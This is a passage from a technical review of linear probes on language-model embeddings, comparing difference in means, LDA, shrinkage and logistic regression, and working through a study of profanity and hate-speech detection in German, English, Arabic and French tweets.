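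Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested probes under such a shift. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes for the correct answer on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob. On their scale, 0 corresponds to a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers and 1 to a probe trained on correct answers with Alice. LDA averaged 0.60, logistic regression 0.68 and difference in means 0.69. LDA's lower score fits the argument that it depends more on the training data, but a poor estimate of S may also have lowered it, because each task had at most 4,000 training examples and the largest models' vectors had more coordinates than that.

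The difference between weights and patterns also matters for changing a model's behaviour. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to the vectors of false statements and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "true", where 0 meant no effect and 1 meant the full difference between false and true statements. They scaled each direction so that adding it raised the probe's score for an average false statement to that of an average true one. With probes trained on statements about cities and tested on Spanish translations, the mean difference scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction 0.13 in the 13-billion-parameter model, but they scored 0.58 and 0.55 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

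The worked example suggests why LDA's weights can be a poor direction in which to move an embedding. Adding the weights, with the same scaling, moves the average neutral sentence to (1.22, −0.98), where it gets the same score as the average profane sentence. But the average profane sentence is at (2, 0), and only adding the mean difference moves the neutral sentence there.

### Logistic regression

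Like LDA, logistic regression models the log odds that a sentence is profane as w·x + b, but it assumes nothing about how the embeddings in each class are distributed. It searches iteratively for the w and b that make the observed labels most probable. Marks and Tegmark prove that the two methods find the same direction if the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance and the data are unlimited. In that case, the tilt they object to in logistic regression is the same correction that LDA makes through S⁻¹.

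LDA and logistic regression give different results when the data are limited or the classes are not Gaussian. When the classes are Gaussian, logistic regression loses information by ignoring their shape. Efron (1975) calculated that it is then typically between one half and two thirds as efficient as LDA, so it would need about one and a half to two times as many examples to do equally well. *Asymptotic Efficiency of Logistic Regression Relative to Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Ruiz-Velasco, 1991) shows that this ratio does not depend on the number of coordinates. Both results apply as the number of examples becomes large compared with the number of coordinates, so they are little guide to a probe with 20 examples and 768 coordinates.

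In 2001 Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, which treats the coordinates as independent within each class. Naive Bayes can come close to its best accuracy with a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of coordinates, whereas logistic regression may need a number proportional to the number of coordinates. With enough data, though, logistic regression usually ends up more accurate. In the worked example, naive Bayes would ignore the second coordinate and stay at 84% however many sentences it was trained on.

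This result does not carry over directly to LDA, although people sometimes cite it as a reason to prefer LDA when examples are few. Naive Bayes with variances shared between the classes is LDA with all the correlations set to zero, so for 768 coordinates it estimates only 768 variances, whereas full LDA estimates 295,296 separate entries of S. Unless something stabilises that estimate, LDA can easily do worse than logistic regression on a small training set.

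Small training sets cause problems for logistic regression too. When a plane separates the training examples perfectly, scaling up the weights always makes the labels more probable, so the weights keep growing and the fit never converges. The usual remedy is L2 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared weights.

### Two comparisons on language models' vectors

Two papers from 2026 compare all three methods on the same vectors. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes to tell factual answers from hallucinated ones. They used three open models with seven or eight billion parameters and three datasets of 4,135 to 20,000 examples, for nine conditions in total. The models read finished answers instead of writing their own, and the probes received the last token's vector. They fitted each probe on four fifths of the data and tested it on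 the rest, repeating this five times. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.61, so the probes were not simply measuring length.

| Probe | Mean AUROC over nine conditions |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.834 |
| Mean difference plus four further directions | 0.891 |
| LDA with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 0.952 |

Shrinkage makes the estimate of S stable enough to invert. With shrinkage, LDA closed 73% of the gap between the mean difference and the best probe. Lee and colleagues had already rescaled every coordinate to the same variance, so most of LDA's gain must come from accounting for correlations between coordinates, as in the worked example.

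They suggest two reasons why penalised logistic regression was still 0.032 ahead of LDA. The classes may not be Gaussian, or the penalty may help by suppressing useless coordinates. Without the penalty, logistic regression was only 0.008 ahead, which suggests that the penalty matters more. There is also some evidence that the classes are not Gaussian, since both failed tests for a Gaussian shape in all nine conditions. With thousands of examples, such tests detect even small deviations, but some of the distributions were nearly as flat-topped as a uniform one.

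When they removed the mean-difference direction from the vectors, AUROC fell to 0.499, which is weaker evidence than it seems for their conclusion that the signal is overwhelmingly a shift between the means. Removing that direction makes the two class means equal, so every linear score has the same average in both classes, and a linear probe would fall to about chance on any concept. In the worked example, removing the first coordinate also leaves nothing to detect, yet the second coordinate added 11 percentage points of accuracy when both were available. The AUROC of 0.834 that the mean difference achieves alone is better evidence of the size of the shift.

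In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) compared the methods on 17 concepts, including sarcasm, urgency and negation, in six open models of one to three billion parameters. For each of the 102 combinations of concept and model, Henry trained the probes on 400 sentences and tested them on 100, keeping both sentences of each contrasting pair in the same set. The mean AUROC was 0.998 for logistic regression, 0.997 for LDA and 0.965 for difference in means.

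Most of that last gap comes from the 22 of 102 combinations where the mean difference scored below 0.95. LDA added 0.117 in these, but only 0.002 in the 54 combinations where the mean difference already reached 0.99. The 22 combinations were mainly about deception, severity of threats, causation and authorisation. For the last three, logistic regression did at least as well as on other concepts, so the vectors contained the information but the mean difference failed to extract it. On deception, logistic regression also did worse than usual, and Henry suspects that some of the labels are wrong.

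The near-tie between LDA and logistic regression is weaker evidence than the gap, because logistic regression scored a perfect 1.0 in 67% of the combinations, which left little room for either method to beat the other. Logistic regression was clearly ahead on the harder hallucination data, at least with a well-chosen penalty. Together, the two papers suggest that the mean difference is good enough for many concepts but can fail badly on others, and that also fitting LDA or logistic regression is an easy way to find out which concepts those are.

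When sentences come in pairs, the mean difference equals the average of the differences within pairs. Another way to get a direction is to apply principal component analysis to those differences and take the direction along which they are largest. Henry found that this gave an AUROC 0.005 to 0.007 lower on average, depending on the layer. The two directions usually agreed closely, but when their cosine similarity was below 0.90, the principal component's AUROC was 0.139 lower. The directions disagree when pairs differ from one another more than, for example, profane sentences differ from neutral ones.

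### Comparing the directions of two probes

Two probes can have similar accuracy but score individual sentences differently. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* compared the mean difference with two trained probes, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, on questions from Twitter and Reddit. The two trained probes were almost identical. On the Reddit questions, the mean difference had nearly the same AUROC as the trained probes, but its cosine similarity with them was only about 0.5. Across both datasets, only about 40% of the questions that the mean difference ranked in the most rhetorical fifth were also in the trained probes' top fifth.

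Cosine similarity, the usual way to compare two weight vectors, is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Henry used it to track how the mean difference changes from layer to layer, across 29 models and 17 concepts. The directions at the first and last layers of a stretch around a peak in class separation had an average similarity of 0.285, ignoring the sign. In seven of the models, directions estimated from two halves of the data at the same layer had a similarity of about 0.97. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 0.97 comes from layers where the direction is easiest to estimate, but sampling noise is unlikely to explain such a large difference. There is therefore little reason to expect a probe trained at one layer to work unchanged at another.

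But ordinary cosine similarity counts every coordinate equally, including those that hardly vary between sentences. For example, two probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71. If the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.01, the probes give almost the same scores, but if the second has a variance of 100, their scores are only weakly correlated.

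Mahalanobis cosine similarity takes this into account. For weight vectors u and v and data with covariance matrix M, it is

uᵀMv / (√(uᵀMu) × √(vᵀMv))

The Mahalanobis cosine similarity between two probes equals the correlation between their scores on the data used to compute M. For the two probes above, it is 0.995 when the second variance is 0.01 and 0.10 when the second variance is 100. M is computed from all the sentences together, so it includes both the difference between the classes and the variation within them. In the worked example, the difference-in-means probe and LDA have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0.78 and a Mahalanobis cosine similarity of 0.82.

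Ying and colleagues used the measure to study how well probes transfer to new data. They trained logistic regression probes on 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, mostly with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested each probe on other datasets and compared its AUROC with its similarity to a probe trained on the test dataset. A linear fit to Mahalanobis similarity explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC in every setting, compared with 6% to 72% for ordinary cosine similarity.

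AUROC and Mahalanobis similarity fall near a straight line because both depend on the signal-to-noise ratio s. If the classes are balanced, the scores are Gaussian and the test dataset is easy to separate, AUROC is Φ(s/√2) and the Mahalanobis similarity is close to s/√(4 + s²). Both are S-shaped curves in s that flatten out at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a line. The relationship weakens when the reference probe is far from the LDA direction. With a difference-in-means probe as the reference, the line accounted for only 79% of the variation.

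Computing the similarity requires labelled examples from the new dataset to train the reference probe. The same examples can be used to measure the old probe's AUROC directly, so predicting the AUROC from the similarity saves little work. The similarity is more useful for deciding whether two probes detect the same thing. A low ordinary cosine similarity is weak evidence that they detect different things, because the probes may differ along directions in which the sentence embeddings barely vary.

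## Fitting the discriminant with fewer examples than dimensions

LDA needs the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix S, which doesn't exist when S is estimated from only a handful of labelled sentences. Suppose there are 10 profane and 10 neutral sentences, each represented by a 768-dimensional vector. Estimating S starts with subtracting the class mean from each vector. The 10 resulting deviations in each class sum to zero, so at most 9 are linearly independent. With two classes, S therefore has rank at most 18. In the remaining directions, of which there are at least 750, all sentences in a class have the same value, so the estimated variance is zero.

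The classes do vary along those 750 directions, but twenty sentences are too few to show it. The LDA formula, w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), gives more weight to directions along which the classes vary less, so here it would have to divide by zero for each of the 750.

S reaches full rank only at 385 sentences per class, and even then it is a poor estimate. *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2004) describes the problem in terms of eigenvalues, which are the variances along the perpendicular directions in which the deviations are uncorrelated. In a small sample, the largest eigenvalues are too large and the smallest too small. If every coordinate had a variance of 1 and no two were correlated, all 768 eigenvalues of the true covariance would be 1. With 20 sentences, 750 of the eigenvalues of S are 0 and the other 18 average about 43. Inverting S gives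 the most weight to the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, so the probe relies most on the directions about which the sample contains the least information.

### The pseudo-inverse and its error peak

The pseudo-inverse inverts the variances that are above zero and gives all other directions a weight of zero. This always produces a set of weights, but it can discard the direction that best separates the classes. For example, suppose two neutral sentences have embeddings (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), and two profane ones have (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, −1). The first coordinate separates the classes perfectly and does not vary within them, so S has the variances 0, 1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The mean difference is (2, 1, 0), and multiplying it by the pseudo-inverse gives the weights (0, 1, 0). The probe therefore ignores the first coordinate and mislabels one of the four sentences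 it was trained on.

Adding examples can make a probe of this kind worse. Krijthe and Loog (2016), in *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning*, studied two Gaussian classes in 50 dimensions. As they added training examples, the error rose, peaked when the number of examples was close to the number of dimensions, and then fell. For a 768-dimensional vector, the peak would come near 384 examples per class. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) dates the first observation of this peak to 1989 and links it to "double descent", a similar rise and fall in error as the number of features grows.

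Each new example improves the estimate of the class means, which lowers the error. It also adds a direction to the covariance matrix S, raising its rank. Near the error peak, the variance along the added directions is very small and badly estimated, so its inverse is huge. Krijthe and Loog separated the two effects by adding two examples while holding the rank of S fixed. The error then tended to fall, so the growth in rank causes the increase in error.

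They also give an approximation for the error once there are more examples than dimensions. With N examples per class, d dimensions and a distance δ between the class means, in units of the standard deviation within a class,

error ≈ Φ(−(δ/2) / √(T_m × T_S)), where T_m = 1 + 2d/(δ²N) and T_S = 1 + d/(2N − d)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, T_m is the penalty for estimating the means, and T_S is the penalty for estimating the covariance. For d = 50 and δ = 4, the best possible probe would have an error rate of 2.3%. With 26 examples per class, just past the peak, the formula gives 36%. Setting T_S to 1, as if the covariance were known, lowers this to 3.6%, so nearly all of the excess error comes from estimating the covariance. With 100 examples per class, the error rate is 4.6%.

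Unlabelled sentences are easy to collect and can be used to estimate the covariance. Krijthe and Loog kept the number of labelled examples fixed and added unlabelled ones. The error rose more steeply before its peak and fell more slowly after it than when they added labelled examples, because the unlabelled data did not improve the estimates of the class means. In simulations, unlimited unlabelled data generally improved the result when the classes were close together and typically worsened it when they were far apart. They did not use ridge regularisation or shrinkage, which would have reduced the peak.

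### Fewer components, or no correlations

Another option is to reduce the vectors to a few principal components and run LDA on those. Twenty sentences span at most 19 dimensions. S is singular if all 19 components are kept, and the error peaks at 18, so a stable estimate requires far fewer, perhaps five. However, PCA may discard directions that carry the concept. Abdelwahab and colleagues lost accuracy this way even with 80 components, and keeping only five would probably lose more.

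A diagonal covariance, as in naive Bayes, keeps all the coordinates and needs only their variances, which can be estimated roughly from 20 sentences. *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) provides the theoretical case for it. According to the summary in *Sequential Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions Using Individual Discriminant Functions* (2022), the error of Fisher's discriminant approaches 50%, no better than guessing, as the ratio of dimensions to examples grows without limit. The simple remedy is to ignore the correlations between coordinates, as a diagonal covariance does.

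The diagonal rule ignores correlations, so it loses accuracy when they help separate the classes. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) compares the two rules when the means and covariance are known exactly. In one example, the error rate is 30.9% for the diagonal rule and 6.7% for the full discriminant. For standardised coordinates, the diagonal rule does equally well only if the mean difference points along an eigenvector of the correlation matrix, and there is little reason to expect this of a language model's vectors. But the comparison leaves out estimation error, which is the main difficulty with only 20 sentences. Neither result shows which rule is better at a given sample size.

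### Ridge and shrinkage

Ridge regularisation adds the same amount λ to every variance, so S becomes S + λI, where I is the identity matrix. No variance is zero any more, and the inverse exists. Shrinkage does almost the same thing by averaging S with a spherical covariance:

S_a = (1 − a)S + a(tr S/d)I

Here tr S is the sum of the diagonal of S, so tr S/d is the average variance per coordinate, and a lies between 0 and 1. All eigenvalues move towards their average. In the example where the true eigenvalues were all 1, a = 0.9 turns the estimates of about 43 and 0 into about 5.2 and 0.9. The two methods give the same direction when a = λ/(λ + tr S/d), because multiplying the whole matrix by a constant only changes the length of w.

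For the four sentences above, tr S/d is 2/3. The table shows the weights, scaled so that the first is 1 unless it is zero, and the scores they give the training sentences without the constant b.

| Covariance used | Weights | Neutral scores | Profane scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-inverse of S | (0, 1, 0) | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| a close to 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| a = 0.1 | (1, 0.03, 0) | 0.03, −0.03 | 2.03, 2.03 |
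| a = 0.5 | (1, 0.2, 0) | 0.2, −0.2 | 2.2, 2.2 |
| a = 1 | (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.5, −0.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

At a = 1 the sample covariance has no influence, and the result is the difference-in-means probe. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) derives the same limit for a very large ridge. With the boundary halfway between the two means, this probe is the nearest-centroid rule, which gives a sentence the label of the class whose mean is closest. The squared terms in the two distances cancel, as in the derivation of LDA, leaving a weighted sum with weights proportional to m₁ − m₀.

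Ordinary LDA is undefined here, but Sadeghi and Becker show that as a approaches 0, the probe approaches the part of the mean difference that lies outside the span of the within-class deviations. This direction is perpendicular to every deviation, so all profane training sentences get the same score and all neutral ones get another, which statisticians call data piling. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, cite a proof that such directions exist once the number of dimensions is at least the number of examples minus one. Twenty sentences in 768 dimensions meet that condition, whatever the labels mean. A tiny ridge gives the zero-variance directions nearly all the weight, whereas the pseudo-inverse gives them none.

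Between the two ends, someone has to choose a. Ledoit and Wolf derive the value that makes S_a as close as possible, on average, to the true covariance matrix:

a = β²/(α² + β²)

β² is the expected squared error of S, and α² is the squared distance between the true covariance and the spherical one. A noisy S calls for more shrinkage, and a true covariance that is far from spherical calls for less. Both quantities depend on the unknown true matrix, but Ledoit and Wolf show how to estimate them from the training data without assuming Gaussian classes. In their simulations, the theory behind the estimate was a good approximation from about 20 observations and 20 variables. The formula needs no validation set, which is a real advantage with 20 labelled sentences. It does aim at an accurate covariance matrix, however, and the value of a that classifies best may be different.

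*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) applies LDA with this shrinkage to averaged token vectors from a language model to distinguish text written by people from text written by a model.

Sadeghi and Becker measured how much the choice of a matters. They computed the whole range of probes, from almost no shrinkage to the plain mean difference, for truthfulness and sentiment in three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In all six combinations, held-out AUROC was highest, at 0.96–0.98, when S and the spherical covariance had roughly equal weight. The mean difference scored 0.60–0.89. They used far more than 20 examples, about 1,000 reviews for sentiment, but still fewer than the vectors had coordinates. With 20 examples, S would be much noisier, so the best a would probably be closer to 1.

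### How a truncated pseudo-inverse removes the class differences

*Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (Qu, 2026) shows that the pseudo-inverse can fail more completely than in the four-sentence example. It examines a family of seven methods that compute directions by combining the total variance, the variance between class means and the variance within classes. Each method projects the vectors onto these directions and gives a new sentence the label of its nearest training sentence. Three of them divide by the within-class variance using a truncated pseudo-inverse, which treats any value below a small cutoff as zero.

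These methods describe a direction by the scores it gives to the training sentences. *Structure and Regularization of Fused Objectives in Kernel Discriminant Analysis* (Qu and Pei, 2026) works through a case with three examples in each of two classes. Suppose a direction gives the scores 2, 4, 6 to one class and −3, −4, −5 to the other. The class averages are 4 and −4, and the deviations from them are −2, 0, 2 and 1, 0, −1. The variance between classes depends only on the averages, and the variance within classes depends only on the deviations. A direction that gives 1 to every example of one class and −1 to every example of the other therefore has zero within-class variance, and it separates the classes best.

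With more dimensions than examples, such a direction normally exists, and its within-class variance is zero, so dividing by it gives infinity. The truncated pseudo-inverse removes this direction. All the variation between class averages lies in score patterns of this kind, so the pseudo-inverse removes all of that variation too. Inverting S itself removes only the part of the mean difference outside the span of the within-class deviations, which is why the probe in the four-sentence example still got three labels right.

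With Fisher's criterion, which maximises between-class variance relative to within-class variance, the matrix that should supply the directions is then exactly zero, so the computer returns directions made of rounding errors. With the method that maximises total variance relative to within-class variance, all the directions it could choose tie when every class has the same number of examples, as is standard in few-shot tests. On a dataset with 77 classes and five examples of each, Qu measured tied values of 77, equal to within about a ten-billionth.

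Ties and rounding errors make the results depend on the hardware. Computers round after every addition, so the last digit of a sum can depend on the order of the additions, which changes with the number of processor threads. That digit normally doesn't matter, but here it determines which directions the method picks. When Qu ran identical computations with 16, 8 and 1 threads, accuracy changed by up to 57 percentage points for the method based on Fisher's criterion, up to 12 for the one with tied values and up to 7 for the third method that uses the pseudo-inverse. It changed by up to 8 for a fourth method, which picks the directions with the smallest within-class variance. It didn't change for logistic regression, nearest centroid or the ridge versions.

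Breaking the ties by a fixed rule makes the result repeatable but not trustworthy. In one test with 77 classes, choosing arbitrarily among the tied directions gave 54% accuracy. Ranking them from lowest to highest variance gave 81%, while ranking them from highest to lowest, the order the method's stated goal suggests, gave 15%. Qu has no explanation for why ranking from lowest to highest works.

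A ridge removes both problems. When the ridge was chosen by cross-validation on the labelled examples, the version based on Fisher's criterion beat the best of the seven original methods in 45 of 48 settings. On six other tasks, including remote sensing, gene expression and faces, Qu and Pei found that ridge versions were 0.8 to 5.7 points more accurate than the best original method. An LDA result obtained with fewer examples than dimensions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how S was inverted.

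### Shrinkage LDA against logistic regression and nearest centroid

Qu's 48 settings also test whether the covariance is worth estimating when labels are scarce. They combine four datasets, three embedding models and four values of k (2, 3, 5 and 10), the number of labelled examples per class. Banking77 contains customer questions to a bank, sorted into 77 intents such as reporting a lost card. CLINC150 has 150 intents, TREC has six types of question and AG News has four news topics. MiniLM and BGE-large are encoders whose embeddings have 384 and 1,024 coordinates, respectively. E5-Mistral is a decoder with seven billion parameters that its developers trained further to produce text vectors with 4,096 coordinates.

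For each setting, Qu drew ten random sets of labelled examples, trained every classifier on each set and averaged the accuracy on the full test set. Shrinkage LDA used one covariance matrix for all classes, estimated from the pooled deviations with Ledoit and Wolf's formula. Some software shrinks each class's covariance separately, which fails with two examples per class. Qu chose the penalty strength for logistic regression by cross-validation on the labelled examples. This tuning changed accuracy by 3 to 4 points compared with the default setting, as much as many of the gaps between methods.

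The table gives accuracy in percent on Banking77 with five examples per class. The last column uses E5-Mistral vectors reduced to 1,024 coordinates by PCA.

| Classifier | MiniLM | BGE-large | E5-Mistral | E5-Mistral, 1,024 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, tuned | 79.7 | 85.4 | 72.0 | 71.9 |
| Nearest centroid | 76.8 | 84.6 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| Shrinkage LDA | 77.1 | 82.1 | 76.0 | 75.4 |
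| Ridge version of Fisher's criterion | 76.3 | 82.6 | 74.3 | 73.0 |

On E5-Mistral, shrinkage LDA beat logistic regression and nearest centroid in all 16 settings, by an average of 3.1 and 7.1 points respectively. Across all 48 settings, however, it matched or beat logistic regression in only 26 and nearest centroid in only 20. On BGE-large it lost to nearest centroid in all 16 settings, so estimating the covariance made the probe worse than ignoring it.

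On the two encoders other than E5-Mistral, LDA did at least as well as logistic regression in 10 of 32 settings, including all 8 on TREC but only 2 of the 24 on the other three datasets. On TREC with MiniLM and five examples per class, LDA reached 52.9% and logistic regression 47.2%, but nearest centroid reached 52.6% without estimating a covariance matrix.

Qu noticed the advantage on E5-Mistral in the first results, then set criteria for testing it before running the test. Shrinkage LDA's gain over nearest centroid was larger on E5-Mistral than on BGE-large in all 16 pairs of settings, by 8.6 points on average. It remained larger in all 8 pairs tested after PCA reduced the E5-Mistral vectors to the same dimension as BGE-large's, so the number of coordinates does not explain the difference. The likely reason is that E5-Mistral's vectors vary strongly in directions unrelated to the classes.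 This would distort the distances that nearest centroid relies on, and LDA would correct for it. A measure of class separation that rescales directions by their variance did rank E5-Mistral first of the three models, but Qu did not examine the geometry directly.

More labelled examples shrink both E5-Mistral's disadvantage and the benefit of LDA. Qu extended the runs to 30 examples per class on Banking77, the most its smallest class allowed, and to 50 on CLINC150. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on BGE-large minus its accuracy on E5-Mistral, in percentage points.

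| Dataset and classifier | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 30 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, logistic regression | 21.7 | 13.4 | 8.3 | 4.0 | – |
| Banking77, ridge version | 19.5 | 8.3 | 4.8 | 3.2 | – |
| Banking77, shrinkage LDA | 11.7 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 2.5 | – |
| CLINC150, logistic regression | 19.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 2.8 |

Switching from logistic regression to LDA closes nearly half of the gap on Banking77 at k = 2, but only 1.5 points of it at k = 30. Most of the apparent weakness of E5-Mistral's vectors with few labels therefore comes from the difficulty of estimating the classifier. Even so, changing the embedding model often helps more than changing the classifier. E5-Mistral with shrinkage LDA matched BGE-large with the better of logistic regression and nearest centroid in only 4 of 16 settings, all on TREC.

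Qu also tried three alternatives to training a classifier on frozen vectors. SetFit, which fine-tunes the encoder on pairs of labelled examples, beat shrinkage LDA on MiniLM in 11 of 16 settings. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did worse than SetFit on the two datasets with many classes. With two or three examples per class, placing the labelled examples in the prompt of a three-billion-parameter chat model worked better than SetFit or LoRA, but by ten examples per class at least one of them had caught up. On TREC, fitting shrinkage LDA and labelling the test set took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for SetFit and 49 for prompting.

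Based on these results, a quick check for a single-concept probe is to fit both nearest centroid and tuned logistic regression, then try shrinkage LDA if nearest centroid performs much worse. Qu also suggests this check but has not tested it as a rule, and the evidence for it comes from one decoder-based model.

The labels in all four datasets are topics, intents or question types, so the results may not carry over to profanity. A two-class probe also has less data for estimating its covariance. With five examples per class, Banking77's 77 classes provide 308 independent deviations from the class means, compared with 8 for a profane–neutral probe. AG News is the closest to the two-class case, with four classes and 16 deviations. Shrinkage LDA matched or beat logistic regression in 5 of the 12 AG News settings, 4 of them with E5-Mistral embeddings.

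## A worked case: profanity in German, English and Arabic tweets

In 2021, few labelled datasets existed for detecting profanity, especially outside English, and they were hard to combine because their creators had followed different rules. Hahn, Ruiter and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Profanity and Hate Speech in Social Media with Semantic Subspaces*, tried to train a detector without such datasets. They wrote 100 German word pairs and 100 German sentence pairs and trained LDA probes on 10 to 100 pairs at a time. They then tested the probes on words and tweets from other sources, including tweets in English, Arabic and French.

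They also tested whether a profanity probe detects hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a group. Profanity and hate speech overlap, but "this fucking bus is late again" is profane without being hateful, and a politely worded tweet can call for expelling an ethnic group. Hate speech without slurs or other open abuse is called implicit hate.

The word experiments use vectors from FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. These vectors have 300 coordinates and were learned from 50 million German tweets. Only the tweet experiments use a transformer, BERT, whose vectors have 768 coordinates.

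### Pairs, components and LDA

Both experiments use a "semantic subspace", a limited set of directions meant to capture one aspect of meaning. Other researchers had already used the idea for gender bias and formality. Hahn and colleagues start from minimal pairs, such as "Arschloch" (asshole) and "Mann" (man), and get a vector for each half. They run PCA on these vectors, project every vector onto the first c components, and train LDA on the result to separate the profane halves from the neutral ones.

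One version of the method centres each pair by subtracting the pair's midpoint from both vectors. Suppose one pair has the vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1), and another has (−5, 1) and (−5, −1), with the profane half first. The first coordinate reflects the topic and the second reflects profanity. Without centring, PCA's main component is the first coordinate, because the topic varies most. Centring turns both pairs into (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the main component becomes the second coordinate. The method uses the centred vectors only to find the components, and LDA still runs on projections of the original vectors.

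Hahn and colleagues chose c by five-fold cross-validation on the pairs. They trained on four fifths of the pairs, measured macro F1 on the remaining fifth, repeated this for each fifth, and kept the c with the best average. This needs no labelled tweets from the target task. The resulting "profane subspaces" had many more dimensions than a single profanity direction, with 15 to 111 components for words, and 14 to 96 for tweets with the German model and no centring.

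### Single words

The profane words in the training pairs were all nouns for people, taken from an online collection of German slurs. Hahn and colleagues matched each with a neutral noun by hand. They tested the probe on three lists of unseen words, each with 25 profane and 25 neutral words. With 90 training pairs and centring, macro F1 reached 96.0 for nouns describing people, 89.9 for other nouns, and 100 for verbs and adjectives. With 10 to 40 pairs, the standard error over five runs was 1 to 5 points, so the choice of pairs mattered fairly little.

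The perfect score on verbs and adjectives is surprising because these words are the least like the training nouns. Hahn and colleagues suggest that the other nouns were harder because they include rare compounds such as "Großmaul" (big mouth). But with 50 words per list, scores of 96.0 and 89.9 mean about two and five errors. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy are roughly 87–99% and 79–96%, so the lists may not differ much in difficulty.

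Spelling may have helped the probe. FastText normally builds a word's vector partly from the character sequences in it, so a new compound that contains a known swear word gets a similar vector. For example, the nearest neighbours of "Spast" (dumbass) include "Spasti" and "Vollspast". Some of the "unseen" words may therefore have been closely related to words in the training pairs.

Hahn and colleagues also removed the profane subspace from a word's vector and replaced the word with its new nearest neighbour. Four annotators rated the original words 6.1 for profanity on a ten-point scale and the replacements 1.9. "Scheisse" (shit) became "schrecklich" (horrible), which works well, but insults for people tended to become "Mann" (man) or "Frau" (woman). The annotators rated the similarity between nouns describing people and their replacements at only 2.8 out of 10. The training pairs match insults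 with generic nouns like these, so the subspace probably captures part of the difference between specific and generic words as well as profanity.

Hoeken, Zarrieß and Alacam later applied the projection idea to contextual word vectors in *Identifying Slurs and Lexical Hate Speech via Light-Weight Dimension Projection*.

### Tweets in four languages

Hahn and colleagues made the sentence pairs by sampling 100 German tweets containing words from the slur collection and replacing the swear words by hand. For example, "Ich darf das nicht verkacken!!!" (I must not fuck this up) became "Ich darf das nicht vermasseln!!!" (I must not mess this up).

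They first trained a German BERT further on 9 million German tweets, and a multilingual BERT further on 5 million tweets in each of the four languages. This extra training used no profanity labels, only BERT's usual task of predicting hidden words. They used the mean of the token vectors as the sentence vector.

The test tweets came from existing labelled datasets. For the profanity tests, Hahn and colleagues kept all the profane tweets and an equal number of neutral ones. The table shows the best macro F1 for projected vectors without centring, with the number of training pairs in brackets.

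| Test set | Tweets | German BERT | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, profanity | 222 | 68.9 (50) | 66.1 (80) |
| English, profanity | 186 | – | 74.9 (100) |
| Arabic, profanity | 24 | – | 68.4 (70) |
| German, hate | 3,031 | 63.5 (50) | 59.6 (60) |
| English, hate | 1,153 | – | 65.6 (60) |
| Arabic, hate | 100 | – | 66.2 (70) |
| French, hate | 6,124 | – | 56.1 (30) |

With the German model, projection raised F1 by up to 14.2 points for profanity and 10.9 for hate, compared with LDA on the plain BERT vectors. The advantage was largest with 30 to 40 pairs and had mostly disappeared by 70 to 80. With the multilingual model, the plain vectors were ahead at 10 pairs and then fell behind. At 100 pairs, projection was 20.6 points ahead on English profanity, where the plain vectors had an F1 of about 54, little better than guessing.

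The largest gain in the study, 42.9 points, is for hate speech in French. The best French score was 56.1, so the probe on the plain vectors must have scored about 13 or less. Only 5% of the French test tweets are hateful, so labelling every tweet neutral would score 49 and labelling every tweet hateful would score 5. The plain probe must therefore have flagged most of the neutral tweets, while the best projected probe scored only 7 points more than labelling every tweet neutral. Most of the gain probably comes from the plain probe's badly placed threshold, and AUROC would have shown whether its direction was bad too.

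The results for hate in the other languages are hard to interpret, because those test sets cover offensive language in general. The German category includes insults, abuse and profanity, and the Arabic one combines obscene and offensive tweets. Profane tweets seem to make up about 11% of the offensive tweets in German and a third in English. (The English figure assumes 288 offensive tweets and 865 neutral ones. The paper lists these counts the other way round, but the neutral tweets would then average 28 tokens and the offensive ones 4.) French is the only language whose positive class is labelled simply hate, and it has the lowest score. These results are weak evidence that a profanity probe can detect hate speech without profanity.

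Systems trained directly on the target data did much better, with an F1 of 75.6 on English hate and 82.0 on French. On Arabic, the projected probe beat an earlier trained system by 6.2 points, but the two used different test tweets.

### Uncertainty from the small test sets

The profanity test sets are balanced, so macro F1 is close to accuracy. Treating it as accuracy gives rough 95% confidence intervals of 63–75% for German, 68–81% for English and 48–83% for Arabic. The Arabic interval includes 50%, so that result is compatible with guessing. Each of the 24 Arabic tweets counts for about 4 points, so the reported gain of 22.4 points over the plain vectors amounts to about five tweets. Averaging over five runs reduces the noise from the choice of training pairs, but not the uncertainty from testing on so few tweets. The neutral Arabic tweets are also twice as long as the profane ones, at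 about 14 tokens against 7, so a probe that reacted to length could have scored above chance.
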